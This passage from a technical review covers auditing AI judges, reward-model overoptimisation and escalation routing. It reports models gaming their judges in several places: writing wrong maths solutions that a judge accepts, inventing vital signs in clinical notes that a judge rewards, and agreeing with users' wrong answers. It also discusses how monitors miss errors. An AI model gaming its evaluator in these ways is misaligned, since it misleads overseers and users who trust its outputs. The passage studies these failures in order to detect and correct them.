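The N-fold reduction in checks, compared with random checking, applies to the first guarantee. A mediocre candidate can still have an accurate score, so a team may want the second guarantee. The second audit bases its floor on the worst winners it finds, so it works for any judge, but a poor judge gets a low floor. The audit doesn't show whether the judge passed over a better candidate.

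The third guarantee takes more auditing because the failure could involve any candidate in the pool. If one of the 100 candidates is much better than the winner, it is also much better than the winner of the other 99. The chance of failure is therefore at most 100 times the chance that a fresh candidate is much better than the winner of a separate pool of 99. To keep the chance of failure to at most 10%, the audit has to show that the chance for a single fresh candidate is at most 0.1%.

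Ma and Zhao also prove that the number of evaluations any audit needs grows in proportion to N divided by the permitted failure rate. This lower bound applies only to the third guarantee. It holds because a judge may badly underrate a small group of excellent candidates, and its scores don't reveal which ones they are. Even a perfect judge can fail this audit, because a fresh candidate can beat another pool's winner when every score is correct. On one artificial task, the audit couldn't certify a failure rate below about 73% even for perfect scores.

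Showing that the judge ordered one particular pair correctly takes about as many evaluations as comparing the pair directly, so an audit saves evaluations only if it covers many later decisions.

### The 432 models and the 25-fold saving

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value. Two involved settings for machine-learning models, and the third used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 neural-network designs with recorded accuracies. They trained 432 predictive models and measured how much quality each one lost when it picked from pools of 100 candidates.

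The share of fresh candidates that clearly beat a winner had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with this loss, depending on the task and the training data. For R², the correlation was 0.33 to 0.80. The first correlation is high partly by construction, because with enough rounds the audit measures nearly the same thing as the loss. With only 120 rounds, which is more practical, the audit's correlation with the loss was still 0.80 to 0.94.

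Ma and Zhao also measured how many evaluations a cheap judge saves in a search for designs in the top 1% of NAS-Bench-201. Random search needs about 100 evaluations to find one. The design that a cheap judge rated best out of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so the search needed about 4 evaluations per success.

That figure leaves out the 200 evaluations used to train the judge and the 120 used to audit it. With these included, the saving is 6-fold for a search that needs 25 good designs and 14-fold for one that needs 100. The baseline is also random search, and a search that learned from earlier results might need fewer evaluations than that.

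The saving also depends on the goal. It is possible when any design above a quality bar will do and candidates are easy to generate. Finding the best item on a fixed list requires a true evaluation of every item, unless similarities between items are known. Certifying a choice from the 1,152 settings took an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations, even with an allowed error of 5% of the range.

Each audit applies to only one trained judge and one source of candidates. When Ma and Zhao mixed weaker designs into the pools, some of the old quality floors eventually failed more than the permitted 20% of the time. A new audit of 120 winners fixed this in all 48 tests.

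### Training a model on the scores

Training changes the source of candidates at every step. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard idealised description in which training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βs), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here s is the judge's score and β is the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a model invents a fact in 2% of its replies, and the judge scores these replies 1 point higher than the rest. Their share after training is

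0.02e^β / (0.98 + 0.02e^β),

which is 13% when β is 2, 53% when it is 4 and 89% when it is 6. A judge can look good on the original model's outputs and still cause this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the judge orders two common answers correctly but overrates a third, which the model writes 2% of the time.

Researchers call the result *reward-model overoptimisation*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which true quality improves at first and then falls while the judge's score keeps rising. Sometimes true quality does not improve even at first. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the judge's reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

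In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems with a fixed AI judge and measured how the judge's error rate changed during training. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
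|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

While the judges stayed the same, the models learned to write wrong answers that the judges accepted, such as a fluent solution with a mistake only in the last sum. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even the largest accepted almost half of the wrong answers by the end.

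Wang also trained models on the correct answers to check whether the training method worked. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but showed no clear gain for the smaller one. The small model's limits may therefore explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the largest judge, but they don't explain the sharp falls under the weaker judges. These were short runs with small models, so accuracy may fall at a different speed in other settings.

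Picking the highest-scoring of many answers can cause overoptimisation even without training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the problem was more apparent when the reward model had learned from fewer examples or noisier labels. Choosing an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, reduced the problem compared with always taking the top one.

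### Why the escalation rate should change

In the worked example, the judge flags 18% of outputs, and 1.2% of those it passes are bad. Suppose training lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.4 but leaves its specificity and the share of bad outputs unchanged. The judge then flags 13% of outputs, and 6.9% of those it passes are bad.

A router that reviews only what the judge flags would therefore escalate less as the judge got worse, when it should escalate more. A passed output is worth reviewing if its risk is above 5%, which happens once the judge's sensitivity drops below about 57%. Below that sensitivity, the router should review everything, at a cost of 1 per output. Continuing to follow the judge would cost 1.33 per output at 40% sensitivity.

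A team could recalculate the threshold during training, using new labels from the current model's outputs. This follows from the cost calculation, but the training experiments haven't tested it. Wang's runs had no escalation, and Xu and colleagues kept the uncertainty threshold fixed during each run. Their fixed threshold could still escalate more pairs as the outputs drifted away from the reward model's training data, because the uncertainty estimate depends on that distance.

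Another option is to discard or penalise training examples with uncertain scores, as Lou and colleagues propose. Their models did better when trained this way than when trained on all the examples, and the method didn't need a strong judge. But it can't remove an overrated answer if the judge's estimated uncertainty about that answer is low.

### Retraining the judge

If the judge fails because the system's outputs have changed, developers can update the judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to do this without new labels. The method retrains the reward model on the original pairs of answers but gives more weight to pairs that the system is now more likely to write. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair gets six times the weight.

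On summaries and chatbot answers, this did better than standard training. Like other reweighting, though, it can't make up for kinds of answer missing from the original data. The paper's bound on the reward model's error also gets looser as the largest weight increases, because a few pairs then have a large influence on the result.

The other approach is to collect new labels on the current model's outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this, using labels from a larger reward model instead of people. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but for most methods the improvements got smaller after the third. Training on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them, but no method tested had eliminated overoptimisation after four rounds.

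The choice of outputs to label can matter more than the number of labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Their AI judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. They corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes and then trained the model against the corrected judge.

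Few of the original model's notes showed the problem. When the eight notes came from that model, 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs after training. An alternative method takes the eight notes from a model already optimised against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. With this method the share was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before any training. The quality score rose slightly, from 0.651 to 0.658, whereas the first method lowered it to 0.563. GPT-5.6 assigned the quality scores, not doctors.

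Dandapanthula and colleagues found a larger difference in a simplified test where the judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the optimised model was still wrong more than 33% of the time, compared with 2.1% when their method chose which 256 outputs to label. Like the audit of winners, this method looks for errors among the outputs that optimisation will favour.

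### Escalated cases are a biased sample

A system with a router already collects reference labels, because every escalated case gets one. Xu and colleagues suggest feeding these cases back into the reward model but didn't test the idea. The router chooses which cases get labels, so if it escalates only uncertain verdicts, the new labels never include the judge's confident errors, which optimisation can exploit most easily.

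A router that escalates only flagged outputs also gets no labels for the bad outputs the judge misses. If the shop's judge flags 1,800 of 10,000 replies and 900 of those are bad, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, because nobody read the other 8,200 replies, which include 100 more bad ones.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of being labelled. A router that never reviews confident verdicts breaks this condition, and more data on escalated cases won't fix it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) recommends choosing cases to label partly at random, so that the chance of a label is known.

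*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of data labelled by AI, describes a suitable design. People read every flagged record and a random sample of the rest, then use the errors in the sample to correct the records nobody read. For the shop, a 5% audit of accepted replies would mean 410 extra reviews. On average, these would find 5 bad replies. Each audited reply stands for 20 accepted ones, so the estimated number of misses is 100 and the estimated sensitivity is

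900 / (900 + 5 × 20) = 90%.

This estimate is rough because it rests on only 5 misses, and a 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 80% to 97%. But if optimisation had lowered the sensitivity to 40%, a 5% audit would find about 30 bad replies, so even a small audit would reveal the drop.

The same weights can correct the data used for retraining. Of the 2,210 labelled replies, 905 (41%) are bad. A judge trained on them without weights could learn that bad replies are about four times as common as they are. Counting each escalated reply once and each audited one 20 times restores the correct share of 10%. But a single wrong label in the audit then also counts 20 times.

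The audit can sample accepted replies at different rates. A team could review 20% of the highest-scoring replies and 2% of the others, giving them weights of 5 and 50. This would focus reviews where optimisation is likely to find overrated outputs, while still giving every reply some chance of review. Ma and Zhao's experiments support including both groups. When they labelled only the candidates a judge scored highest, they needed 1,800 training labels to reach the third guarantee in the table, compared with 600 random labels, because the judge learned too little about the rest. But when a judge's only fault was overrating some candidates, correcting its highest scores first fixed the problem after 50 to 530 corrections, while 6,400 random corrections were not enough.

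After retraining, the team needs a new random audit. The earlier labels have become training data, so the judge may do better on them than on new replies.
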